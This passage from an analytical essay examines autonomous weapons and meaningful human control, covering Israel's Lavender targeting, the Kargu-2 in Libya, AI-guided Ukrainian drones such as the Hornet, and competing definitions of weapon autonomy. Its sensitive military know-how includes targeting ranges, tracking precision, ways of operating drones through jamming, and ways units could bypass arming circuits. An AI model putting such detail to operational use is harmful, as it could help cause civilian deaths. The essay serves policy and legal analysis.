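None of these requires a person to approve each shot. An automatic ship's gun can be under meaningful human control if the captain understands it and knows what is flying nearby. A drone strike may not be, even if somebody approves it individually. The standard therefore divides weapons differently from the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

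Horowitz and Scharre left open whether the control has to lie with the general who sets the rules of engagement, the officer who orders an attack or the soldier who fires. They also noted that people disagree about what the phrase is for. Some see it as a way to make sure weapons comply with existing law, while others want a new legal requirement that would rule out certain weapons even if they could be used lawfully.

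### Twenty seconds

A quick decision can still pass this test. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft that is too far away to see and appears only in sensor data, and Horowitz and Scharre consider that meaningful control. The pilot can combine the sensor data with what she knows about the weapon, the likely targets and the general situation, whereas B. had only a rating above the threshold and a man's voice.

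His decisions were certainly conscious, because he knew that his approval would normally lead to a bombing, but they were barely informed. Nobody required him to find out why Lavender had marked a person, and he described himself as a mere "stamp of approval".

The approval fails most clearly in the second component. Being male is very weak evidence of belonging to an armed group. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people and 100 of them are mistakes, 10 women and 90 men. The voice check removes the women and leaves 90 mistakes among 990 people, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%. If B. takes 20 seconds over each name, he spends more than five and a half hours achieving this reduction.

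Horowitz and Scharre allow operators to rely on decisions that other people have made, so a pilot who bombs a building doesn't have to repeat the work of the staff who selected it. B. could say in his defence that he relied on the colleagues who had tested Lavender. But they had only established how often the program was right overall, and according to the officers, nobody had examined the particular man he was about to approve as a target. The law also requires someone to weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage, and a fixed allowance for all junior suspects settles that before anyone knows who is in the house.

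On design and testing, the random sample has some value, but it became less informative each time the army moved the threshold. One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers, which would have trained the program to flag people like them. According to B., the most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. No step in the procedure could catch this, since any of them would pass the voice check.

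If analysts followed the directives that the army describes and independently examined each target, their approvals could meet all three components. Meaningful control therefore depends on how people reviewed the targets, which is much harder to establish than whether somebody approved them. Records of how long each approval took and how many targets the officers rejected would help establish this. An army could also test its officers by adding known civilians to a practice list and counting how many they remove.

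### Judgment or command instead of control

The United States has resisted the word "control" and argued for requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes part of the American case, a statement by the US delegation in Geneva. The delegates argued that an operator might have meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment if he was "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes recommended by the weapon system". They added that automation can itself be a way of carrying out human judgment.

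This objection to meaningful human control is mostly about words. The person who reflexively presses a button is Horowitz and Scharre's own example of control that is *not* meaningful, the person in the room with the light bulb. The American point works only against people who take control to mean the technical ability to steer or stop a weapon. But it describes B.'s job very well, and it suggests that 20-second approvals would fall short of the American standard too, if that standard applied to targeting software.

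Hepworth and colleagues think that meaningful human control is too restrictive because it assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people micromanage them. They propose replacing it with "meaningful human command". They draw on Australian military doctrine, in which control is a fairly narrow authority over how others carry out orders, while command includes overall responsibility and accountability. Many Western armies practise "mission command", in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk and lets subordinates work out the details. Under their proposal, people would increasingly command machines in the same way as the machines become more capable.

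The criticism applies more to ICRAC's version of meaningful human control than to the three components, which already allow missiles that nobody can recall. The proposal would also require very capable machines. Mission command works because a subordinate understands what the commander is trying to achieve, which is close to the "higher-level intent" in the old British definition of autonomy. Unlike a machine, a lieutenant who misunderstands her orders can also face a court martial. Hepworth and colleagues themselves find that machines can meet several of the principles of mission command only in some contexts.

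An earlier version of the idea depends less on the machine's understanding. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, compares the orders for an autonomous weapon to an advance care directive, in which patients decide about their medical treatment before they become unable to. Commanders would work through a weapon's likely decisions beforehand, slowing down very fast systems in simulation so that people can follow each step. They would then sign an "advance control directive" that fixes what the weapon may do and who is responsible. This lets people think carefully while they still have time, but the directive can only cover situations that somebody foresaw. Devitt proposes a method and leaves the legal and ethical limits for others to set.

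A command-based approach to Lavender would focus less on B. and more on whoever set the threshold, approved the list for general use and fixed the number of acceptable civilian deaths. This is an advantage because those decisions affected far more people than any single approval did. The danger is that an army could treat a signature on the general policy as a reason to stop examining individual targets. The army would also have to make sure that important decisions reached someone with the authority to make them. One of the officers told +972 that he had added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system in a single day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped.

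## Drones in Libya and Ukraine whose human input is hard to verify

The Israeli army and its critics agree that an officer approved each strike involving Lavender, but disagree about how meaningful that approval was. For some drone strikes, outsiders can't establish whether anyone approved the attack. The same drone may need an operator's approval to attack on one flight and attack without it on the next.

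### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes, became famous because of one paragraph in a 548-page UN report, *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The paragraph describes an offensive, begun in March 2020, in which forces of the UN-backed government in Tripoli drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops. According to the panel, unmanned combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 then "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

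The panel's wording supports much less than the headlines that soon followed, which suggested that killer robots had hunted people for the first time. The "or" leaves open which kind of weapon carried out any particular attack, and "remotely engaged" could easily describe a pilot at a control station. The sentence about connectivity describes the drones' programming but does not establish that the link was off when they attacked. James Vincent of The Verge made this last point in a June 2021 article, which Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the Red Cross's website.

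Vincent also wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. In the panel's text, the sentence containing those words directly follows a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to be about those systems. It is therefore weak evidence that a Kargu-2 killed anybody, with or without an operator.

The manufacturer, STM, advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" that would work against stationary or moving targets, including people. But after the UN report, its chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, denied that the drone attacks autonomously and said that an operator presses a button, according to the EurAsian Times. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* notes that the allegations came from confidential sources and quotes a Turkish official named Demir, who also denied them, as saying that the Turkish armed forces have an unambiguous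 procedure for giving the final order. However, the panel described an offensive by Libyan forces with Turkish weapons, so the Turkish procedure doesn't establish what the Libyan crews did.

Experts who read the same paragraph came to different conclusions. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald, of King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but did not think anyone knew whether it had. He also pointed out that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. The question may never be answered because, as Kallenborn put it, "the Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually."

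The debate mostly overlooked the possibility that an operator picked out a vehicle on screen and left the drone to fly the last stretch without a data link. That would fit the phrase "without requiring data connectivity", but hardly the word "find". Many drones in Ukraine now work this way.

### When the link fails after the choice

A pilot steers a short-range attack drone by a live video picture that arrives by radio. Jammers cut the picture, and some Russian vehicles carry their own, so the pilot often loses the drone just as it gets close. Terminal guidance deals with this by giving the last part of the flight to a computer on board:

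1. The pilot flies the drone towards the enemy and looks for a target.
2. The pilot, sometimes with help from recognition software, chooses a vehicle and locks the drone onto it.
3. The radio link weakens or fails.
4. The computer keeps the vehicle in the camera's view and steers into it.

The last human input is the lock in step 2. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) gives the average range of target recognition in combat as 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour would cover 1 kilometre in 40 seconds. If the link has failed, nobody can call off the attack in that time, even if a bus pulls up beside the target.

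ZIR, one of the kits that CSIS describes, is a computer and camera about the size of a bar of soap, which manufacturers can fit to almost any strike drone. It can follow a vehicle moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour and has a precision of roughly 90 centimetres.

Under the usual definition, a drone is not autonomous if a person selected the particular vehicle it attacks. In American terms it is semi-autonomous, like a homing missile that a commander fires at ships he has chosen. It is not autonomous under the Red Cross definition either, because the operator knows what it will hit, and roughly when and where.

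In mid-2025, Russian and Ukrainian drones apparently still normally relied on a human operator. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, both sides' drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* also mentions Russian use of AI-enhanced drones, and reports that many of the new weapons keep a person involved, at least to designate the target.

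### Hit rates with and without guidance

CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation, which includes the final approach, raised the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It also said that one or two drones could now do what had taken eight or nine. The two claims are roughly consistent. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, one success takes 1/*p* drones on average, which is 5 to 10 at the old rates and fewer than 1.5 at the new ones.

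CSIS's summary that strikes became "three to four times" more likely to succeed fits less well. That is right if the old success rate was 20%, but at 10% the improvement would be seven- or eightfold. The study drew on interviews with officials and manufacturers, so all these figures are best treated as estimates. It also counted landing within a "reasonable radius" as success, so a strike did not have to hit a precise point.

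A Ukrainian pilot called Bohdan, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and performed badly against vehicles on rough ground.

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 drone purchases to have AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). According to the newsletter Trench Art, short-range drones got AI guidance on a large scale in 2025, and larger fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

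These numbers measure how much more often a drone reaches its target when it no longer needs a radio link, not how well a machine chooses targets.

### When the link fails before the choice

The fixed-wing drones are a harder case because they fly far behind the front and may lose contact before anyone has seen a target. In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry explained how it guides them, in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). An operator flies the drone to a chosen square on the map, where the onboard computer takes over navigation and targeting. The computer finds the drone's position by comparing roads and rivers below with stored satellite images. It searches the video for military equipment that matches patterns from its training and automatically marks a valid target, and the drone dives.

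This account includes no operator approval after the handover. If it is complete, the last human input is the decision to send the drone to that square, and the machine chooses which truck to destroy. In that case, the drone is an autonomous weapon under both the American and the Red Cross definitions, like the Harpy when it searches for radars. "Military trucks in this square" is a class of targets rather than a chosen group. The chair of the UN talks also drew this distinction in 2026.

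The best known of the AI-enabled drones that Ukraine uses against Russian logistics is the Hornet, an American-designed polystyrene model that costs about $6,000. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps says that units send drones along assigned stretches of road in "hunting mode", with a list of vehicle types to look for. The software can recognise a target and attack it without the operator, so a crew can launch several drones at once. The officer first says that a person "usually" makes the decision, then that Azov's policy is that "the decision should be made exclusively by the operator".

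For *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*, the journalist Okunev (2026) spent several days with a different Hornet crew. The operator watched the video, gave a "confirm" command and placed a cursor over a vehicle. The drone then locked on and guided itself. But the unit's deputy commander for drones said the Hornet handles detection, guidance and impact in "fully automated modes".

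These accounts are compatible if human approval is a setting the crew can change. A crew with a working link can insist on confirming every target. If a jammer cuts the link before a truck appears, the crew must either accept losing the drone or let it search for and attack targets by itself. A Hornet can stay in the air for up to two hours, so it could operate without the crew for far longer than the 40 seconds of a typical final approach. The amount of human input would then depend partly on when the enemy starts jamming.

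Whether Ukraine lets a drone select its own targets also depends on where the drone is going. According to DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025), Ukraine did not allow its deep-strike drones to do so in October 2025, because they spend so much time over Russian cities.

Software by the Ukrainian company Swarmer falls between the two cases. According to The Decoder, an operator selects an area and authorises the attack once someone or something has identified a target. The drones then decide among themselves which one will strike and when. The operator approves the target but not the timing. For the Red Cross, part of the problem with autonomous weapons is that the user does not know exactly when they will strike.

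| Drone | Last human input | What the machine does afterwards | Class in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range drone without guidance | Steering until impact | Nothing | Not autonomous |
| Short-range drone with target lock | Locking onto one vehicle | Follows it and dives | Semi-autonomous |
| Swarmer group | Authorising an attack on an identified target | Decides which drone strikes and when | Semi-autonomous, though the machine sets the time |
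| Hornet with a confirming operator | Placing the cursor and confirming | Follows the vehicle and dives | Semi-autonomous |
| Hornet searching without confirmation | Sending it to a road or map square | Finds, chooses and attacks a vehicle | Autonomous |

The two Hornet rows describe the same aircraft. If "can select and engage" in the American definition is read literally, the aircraft would count as autonomous in both rows, whatever Azov's policy is.

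### The 2024 test near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist that Ukraine had already let drones kill people without anyone choosing the targets. By his account, ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode" cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked in a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* is based on that interview.

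Nobody watched the attack through the drones' cameras. Afterwards, piloted drones flew over the area, and their crews concluded that the dead included "a couple of soldiers" and that the swarm had also destroyed a truck. Because there was a lot of artillery on that front, seeing a body or a burnt truck from the air some time later may not even be enough to establish which weapon was responsible.

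The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), it officially maintains that it fields no weapons that select and engage targets without a human, and that it prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. The prohibition presumably covers only the decision to attack, because the defence ministry openly describes software steering drones through the final dive.

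### What a wreck can and cannot establish

Russian forces have had many Hornets to examine. A Russian organisation that trains drone operators produced a 100-page study of one, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 investigation. The organisation found Qualcomm processors that can analyse pictures from several cameras with AI. But when Russian forces took a Hornet apart, they did not obtain the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*.

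An inspector can tell from the cameras and processor that the drone is probably able to recognise a truck, but not whether it chose this one, because it needs much the same parts to follow a vehicle that an operator has marked as to search for one by itself. In the example of the gun at the gate, she could at least see that an engineer had disconnected the guard's button. In a Hornet, human input depends instead on a software setting and the crew's habit of using it.

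The software alone wouldn't show how much human input there was on this flight either. It might contain a search mode without any sign that the crew had used it. Even a record of the active mode wouldn't show whether an operator who pressed "confirm" had looked at the picture first.

Video is not much better evidence of human input. In many clips, a red square appears around a Russian vehicle and the drone dives at it. The square could mark a target chosen by the operator or by the machine. Khomenko's article about footage from April 2026 is titled *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own*, while RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, described the Hornet's homing as semi-autonomous in July. When France 24 asked, the manufacturer declined to comment and the Ukrainian army did not reply.

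Most flights leave no public trace. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or over 3,000 a month, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. RSIS reports 130 strikes on logistics vehicles by drones of this range in May 2026, as assessed by analysts. The months and targets differ, and many drones miss, but outside analysts evidently examine only a small share of the attacks. The phrase "AI guidance and targeting" also covers drones whose operators confirm every target.

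Radio monitoring might sometimes show whether a person chose the target. If a drone lost its link half an hour before it hit a moving truck, the operator could hardly have chosen that truck. But monitors would have to confirm that the link was lost, and silence on the usual military frequencies is weak evidence of that. According to a Russian military blogger cited by France 24, the Hornet's control signal is hidden in civilian wifi traffic, and some Ukrainian units have also added Starlink terminals.

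### Would sophistication be easier to verify?

A measure based on the machine's decision-making has one advantage here, because an inspector with a working copy of the drone can test what it recognises without reconstructing a particular flight. She could show it a thousand labelled pictures of army trucks, ambulances, decoys and empty roads, count the mistakes, and repeat the test the next day. The hardware alone can also show that some drones lack this ability, since a drone with no processor capable of analysing images can't search for trucks by sight.

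But she would need the software, and Ukrainian developers encrypt theirs so that anyone who captures a drone can't copy it. A good score might also become outdated with the next software update. Performance depends on the surroundings too. Russian crews have painted zebra stripes on trucks to confuse the recognition software, but a Hornet operator told Okunev that they were welcome to continue, so the two sides disagree about whether this works.

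A bigger difficulty is that a Hornet whose operator confirms each target would get the same score as one that chooses its own targets, so the inspector couldn't tell from the score who made the choice. A Harpy would do very badly on the pictures, although no person chooses its target either.

People also disagree about how capable a machine must be to count as autonomous. CSIS concluded in March 2025 that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine, mainly because AI was not good enough. It used a general American definition of autonomy as the ability to pursue goals with little supervision in complex and unpredictable environments. Stop Killer Robots wrote in August 2026 that autonomous weapons had reached the battlefield in Ukraine. The technology had improved in those 17 months, but better inspection of the drones wouldn't have settled the disagreement about how much capability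 autonomy requires.

### Logs, locks and limits

Human input would be easier to verify if the control station recorded each lock, each confirmation and the moment the link failed. Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, and a one-way drone usually destroys its own memory, but the control station survives the strike.

Suppose such a log records a confirmed target at 14:02:10 and a lost link at 14:02:25, and another drone films the explosion at 14:02:50. In that case, the operator chose the target. If instead the link failed at 14:02:10 with no target confirmed, and the drone hit a truck at 14:20, the machine very probably chose the target. A log like this would help an army investigate its own crews, but it is less useful to outsiders because the army can alter it or refuse to hand it over. Depositing a digital fingerprint of each log with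 a third party on the same day would make later changes detectable, but it wouldn't reveal false entries or unlogged flights.

Engineers could also build the approval into the weapon, so that the warhead stays unarmed until the operator confirms a target. This would suit terminal guidance, where confirmation comes before the link fails, and an inspector could check for a physical arming circuit more easily than for a policy. But front-line units often rebuild their drones. The Azov officer's colleagues fit new engines and communications to the Hornet, and he thinks every unit should have its own drone laboratory. A laboratory able to make those changes could probably also bypass an arming circuit, and would have good reason to if jamming cut the link before the operator could confirm a target.

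In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu argues that the law of armed conflict does not require human judgement at the point of attack. Commanders can comply by restricting where and when a drone operates without supervision, for example to places with no civilians. An investigator would then examine those orders, which are human input from before the launch and leave a written record, instead of looking for the moment of choice. Nasu recognises a difficulty that closely fits the Libyan case. Retreating soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender, which makes it illegal to attack them, and an order written before the flight can't specify which soldiers those will be.

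The Red Cross proposed similar limits in a 2021 statement that Rešlová also reprints. For the autonomous weapons it would not prohibit, it wanted human supervision and restrictions on the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the presence of civilians. Outsiders could check several of these without knowing who chose the target. A wreck found 50 kilometres outside the permitted area is evidence of a breach, and so is a bombed house if the rules allow only military vehicles. Outsiders could not check supervision this way, because a burnt-out fuel tanker inside the area would look the same whether or not an operator had been watching.

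## A definition built on the machine's internal rules, and its critics

For people who measure autonomy by the machine, even a complete record of what a drone's operator did would not settle whether the drone was autonomous. If no person chose the truck, the drone might still have been only following instructions that a programmer had written months earlier. Alwardt and Krüger (2016), in *Autonomy of Weapon Systems*, a short study from a peace research institute in Hamburg, complained that definitions based on human control cannot distinguish an autonomous machine from one that only follows such instructions. They reviewed several of these definitions, including Human Rights Watch's three kinds of loop and a five-level scale by Noel Sharkey. At Sharkey's level 1, a person selects the target and starts the attack, and at level 5 a program does both alone. A machine at level 5 might be very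 sophisticated or might just apply a fixed rule.

The two researchers added more measurements. One was the complexity of the environment, so that an unsupervised machine counts as "automatic" in predictable surroundings and "autonomous" in unpredictable ones. Another was "system intelligence", on a scale from 1 (very simple sensing) to 7 (a self-learning machine that can assess any complex situation as a human operator would). They estimated scores for four weapons, including the Reaper, an American armed drone with a remote crew:

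| Weapon | Environment (4 = among civilians) | Human control (1 = total, 4 = none) | System intelligence (7 = highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Phalanx | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Cruise missile | 2 to 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Reaper | 2 to 4 | 2 | 4 |

The scores are only illustrative, but some are odd. The cruise missile is rated as under total human control because people program its actions in advance. A mine's only action is also programmed in advance, yet it gets the lowest score for control, presumably because nobody chooses its victim or when it explodes. So the scale for human control already depends partly on pre-programming, which the study had set out to treat separately. The mine's environment score is also too low once the war has ended and the minefield is farmland again. Alwardt and Krüger accepted that their method doesn't draw a sharp line between automatic and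 autonomous weapons, and doubted that one was possible.

### Twelve official definitions compared

Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, thought that computer science could supply such a line. They began by comparing twelve definitions that states and international organisations had published between 2012 and 2020. Besides the American, British, Chinese, NATO and Red Cross texts, these included:

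| State | The human's part | The machine's part |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Not mentioned | Composes and selects courses of action from its understanding of the world |
| France | No supervision and no link to the chain of command | Moves, adapts, targets and fires; would probably learn |
| Germany | Completely excluded from decisions about the weapon's use | Not specified |
| Netherlands | Decides to deploy the weapon, knowing that nobody can stop the attack | Selects and engages targets that match predefined criteria |
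| Norway | No operator intervenes | Searches for, identifies and attacks targets, including people |
| Switzerland | Partly or fully replaced in the use of force | Carries out tasks that humanitarian law governs |

The twelfth text, from Israel, was closer to a refusal to define the term. The Israeli delegate said such weapons should not be regarded as "deciding" anything, because humans always decide.

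Taddeo and Blanchard identified four characteristics that they called recurring: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control, and the purpose of use. By their own count, though, only the French and Chinese texts mention learning. They included adaptation mainly because they thought learning makes a weapon harder to predict and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for what the weapon does. The French paper had argued that a lawful autonomous weapon would probably need to learn, because nobody could program every situation it might meet in a city. Such a weapon might then select targets by criteria no programmer had set. Taddeo and Blanchard faulted both the Pentagon and the Red Cross for leaving adaptation out of their definitions.

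Their own definition, which they call value-neutral, describes an autonomous weapon system as an artificial agent that:

1. can change its own internal states to achieve a goal in a changing environment, without the direct intervention of another agent;
2. *may* also be able to change its own transition rules without such intervention;
3. is there to exert kinetic (physical) force against a person or an object;
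4. can identify, select or attack the target without another agent's intervention.

### States, inputs and transition rules

A machine's state is the condition it is in at a given moment, such as "searching" or "attacking". An input is something that reaches it from outside, such as a camera picture. A transition rule determines which state comes next. If *s* is the present state and *i* the input, the next state *s*′ is:

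*s*′ = δ(*s*, *i*)

The Greek letter δ (delta) stands for the whole set of transition rules. The simplest machines of this kind have exactly one rule for every combination of state and input, as Leeds explains in *Dynamic Discipline and FSMs revisited*, course notes on digital circuits. When the machine should do nothing, the rule leads back to the same state.

Taddeo and Blanchard took their criteria largely from *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004), which names three properties of an agent. An agent is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing state, autonomous if it can change state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change δ, the rules by which it changes state.

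Suppose two loitering munitions search a stretch of countryside for tanks. Each has a classifier that gives every object a score *p* between 0 and 1, its estimate that the object is a tank. Both start with the same rule:

δ(searching, *p*) = attacking if *p* ≥ 0.90, and searching otherwise

The first munition keeps this rule for the whole flight. The second lowers its threshold by 0.05 after every ten objects it rejects, but never below 0.75. Its designers reasoned that if the munition has found nothing for a long time, the tanks are probably camouflaged and score lower than usual. Both munitions fly the same route and encounter the same objects. Apart from the three in the table, no object scores above 0.70.

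| Object | Score | First munition | Second munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd, a tractor | 0.78 | Threshold 0.90: ignores it | Threshold 0.90: ignores it |
| 33rd, a tractor of the same model | 0.78 | Threshold 0.90: ignores it | Threshold 0.75: attacks it |
| 40th, a tank | 0.93 | Threshold 0.90: attacks it | Already destroyed |

The second munition responds differently to two tractors with the same score because, by the time it encounters the second tractor, it has rejected enough objects (32) to lower its threshold three times. Its designers could calculate the threshold for any number of rejections, but they could not know before launch how many objects it would encounter. Both munitions satisfy the first condition of Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, since each goes from searching to attacking by itself, but only the second munition appears to use the option in the second condition.

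An engineer could, however, describe the second munition in a way that leaves its rules unchanged, by including the threshold and the number of rejections in its state. After 14 rejections, the munition would be in the state (searching, 0.85, 14), and one rule, written before launch, would cover everything it does. Floridi and Sanders allow for this by assessing all three properties at a chosen "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. A commander who looks only at whether the munition is searching or attacking will think that its rules have changed, while the programmer will think that it has followed them exactly.

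Taddeo and Blanchard wanted a clear, binary test of whether a weapon can adapt, but they didn't specify the level of abstraction at which an inspector should apply it. They also counted a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as part of its internal state. A network that retrained itself in flight would then be changing both its internal state and how it responds to every later picture. This makes the distinction between the first two conditions least clear for the learning systems that worried them most.

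### What the definition lets in and keeps out

Under Taddeo and Blanchard's test, a mine is automatic rather than autonomous because it only reacts to a trigger and doesn't pursue a goal. The goal matters more here than the change of state. A mine with a clock that disarms it after thirty days changes its state without anyone touching it, but few people would call it autonomous for that reason.

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen concludes that the definition excludes Phalanx, a more important case. In his reading, the requirement that a weapon change its own states and transition rules "specifies some kind of learning system", which Phalanx is not. He thinks commanders would refuse to use a weapon that learns because they couldn't predict what it would do.

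But Schraagen's exclusion of guns like Phalanx doesn't fit Taddeo and Blanchard's text. They write that both rule-based and learning systems can qualify, and they give the example of a sensor that detects an incoming object and an algorithm that fires at it, which is a fair description of Phalanx. The gun also tracks an approaching object and updates its predicted path, so its internal state changes constantly.

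The definition therefore also fails to resolve the Hamburg complaint. Alwardt and Krüger wanted to separate autonomous weapons from those that merely follow pre-programmed instructions, but Taddeo and Blanchard count many pre-programmed weapons as autonomous. Among the weapons discussed so far, their definition mainly excludes mines.

### Human control as a separate variable

In Taddeo and Blanchard's account, whether a person controls a weapon depends on how an army deploys it and does not affect whether the weapon is autonomous. An autonomous weapon may be deployed with a human in, on or out of the loop. Each of the two munitions could therefore operate in three ways, and all six combinations are autonomous weapons under their definition.

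Under the Pentagon's definition, by contrast, the two combinations with a human in the loop are semi-autonomous. Taddeo and Blanchard can count them as autonomous because their fourth condition requires only that the weapon identify, select *or* attack the target by itself. A munition that finds a tank and then waits for permission meets this condition because it has identified a target. Read literally, the condition also covers a drone that dives by itself at a vehicle its pilot has marked, so in this respect their definition is broader than the Pentagon's.

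They give three reasons for the separation. First, autonomy differs from control, since automation makes human intervention unnecessary but doesn't make human control impossible. They criticise the French text for confusing the two. Second, governments could then discuss how much control they want over a weapon regardless of what machines become able to do. Third, they wanted to stop states from avoiding regulation by arguing, as they say Russia does, that fully autonomous weapons don't exist yet.

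A practical advantage of the separation is that an army could not reclassify a drone like the Hornet by adding or dropping a requirement that operators confirm each target. The disadvantage is that the class no longer shows whether a person approves attacks, which is the main concern of many people who want a treaty. A regulator who adopted the definition would need a second rule about human control, which would raise most of the hard questions.

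### Lundgren and Wood's objections

The most detailed criticism comes from the philosophers Björn Lundgren and Nathan Wood. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an initial draft dated 3 November, treat a definition as a tool that people should judge by how well it serves its purpose. A geneticist may need to define a yellow Labrador by its genes, for example, while a hunter needs to know that it retrieves birds. For a basic definition of autonomous weapons, they want accuracy, usefulness and wording that non-scientists can accept, along with three kinds of neutrality:

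- **It should not prejudge later debates.** If every autonomous weapon were unpredictable by definition, nobody could have an open argument about whether such weapons can be lawful.
- **It should be neutral about time.** Nobody should write a definition to ensure that the weapons don't exist yet, as they suspect the old British doctrine did.
- **It should be neutral about use.** The same basic definition should cover weapons against people and weapons against equipment, whether lethal or not.

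They call the American and Red Cross approach the "standard view" and take Taddeo and Blanchard as the best example of a "demanding view". Among other things, they object to the word "agent". They argue that an agent can make genuine choices and bear responsibility for them, which no existing machine can do, so a definition that requires agency applies only to machines in science fiction.

This isn't a serious problem for Taddeo and Blanchard, who take the word "agent" from computer science and don't use it in this way. Floridi and Sanders explicitly allow for agents without free will, mental states or responsibility, and Schraagen assumes that "artificial agent" here just means software. A lawyer might still misread the word, which is a good reason to choose another for a treaty, but that doesn't make the class empty.

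The objection to "kinetic force" is stronger. Lundgren and Wood point out that armies also attack by jamming signals and breaking into computer networks, and that a machine could do either without human input. They raise a similar problem with limiting targets to physical entities, since a jammer may block navigation for everyone in an area without aiming at any particular object. The Pentagon's directive covers a jammer that picks its own targets, whereas Taddeo and Blanchard's definition probably doesn't.

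A definition still needs some limit, as Lundgren and Wood's own criticism of the standard view shows. They object that the standard view could cover a propaganda chatbot, which "selects" people online and "engages" them by posting messages. Since they reject physical force as the limit, they need another way to exclude the chatbot. Their basic definition covers only "weapon systems", which helps only if people already agree on what counts as a weapon.

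They also object to defining a weapon by the purpose of its deployment. An armed drone that can attack by itself would stop being an autonomous weapon whenever its owners sent it out only to take photographs, and become one again if they changed its orders in mid-flight. A self-driving car would become an autonomous weapon if insurgents used it to ram a gate. This criticism is right, but Taddeo and Blanchard could answer most of it by basing the definition on what the designers built the machine to do.

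### Is the class unlawful by definition?

Lundgren and Wood consider their legal objection the most important. They argue that a weapon able to rewrite its own rules could never pass the tests the law requires. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Article 51 prohibits attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. In Lundgren and Wood's view, defining autonomous weapons as weapons that change their own programming therefore makes them illegal by definition.

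The original wording does not support this. It says an autonomous weapon "may also be endowed" with the ability to change its transition rules, so the class can include weapons without that ability. One example is the munition with the fixed threshold, which a weapons reviewer could test any number of times. Lundgren and Wood write that the definition requires an ability to change internal states and "potentially also programming", but they then argue as if the ability to change programming were required.

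Any computer changes its internal states when it runs a program, so they would be wrong to reply that such changes are enough to make a weapon unlawful. A homing missile changes its internal states when it switches from cruising to following a target. The weapons in Lundgren and Wood's own definition would have to do the same to identify and select anything.

Taddeo and Blanchard are partly responsible for the misunderstanding. When they explain their definition, they drop the "may" and describe an agent "endowed with some abilities for changing its transition rules". They also describe adaptation as essential to the ethical and legal debate. Lundgren and Wood add that Taddeo and Blanchard's later papers assume that autonomous weapons keep learning in use, and criticise them on that basis. If so, that is a fault in those papers, because the definition doesn't justify the assumption.

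The word "may" protects the definition from the legal objection, but it also makes the second condition useless for classification, because a weapon belongs to the class whether or not it can change its rules. Taddeo and Blanchard criticised other definitions for not mentioning adaptation, but their own mention of it doesn't affect which weapons count as autonomous and at most reminds reviewers to look for it.

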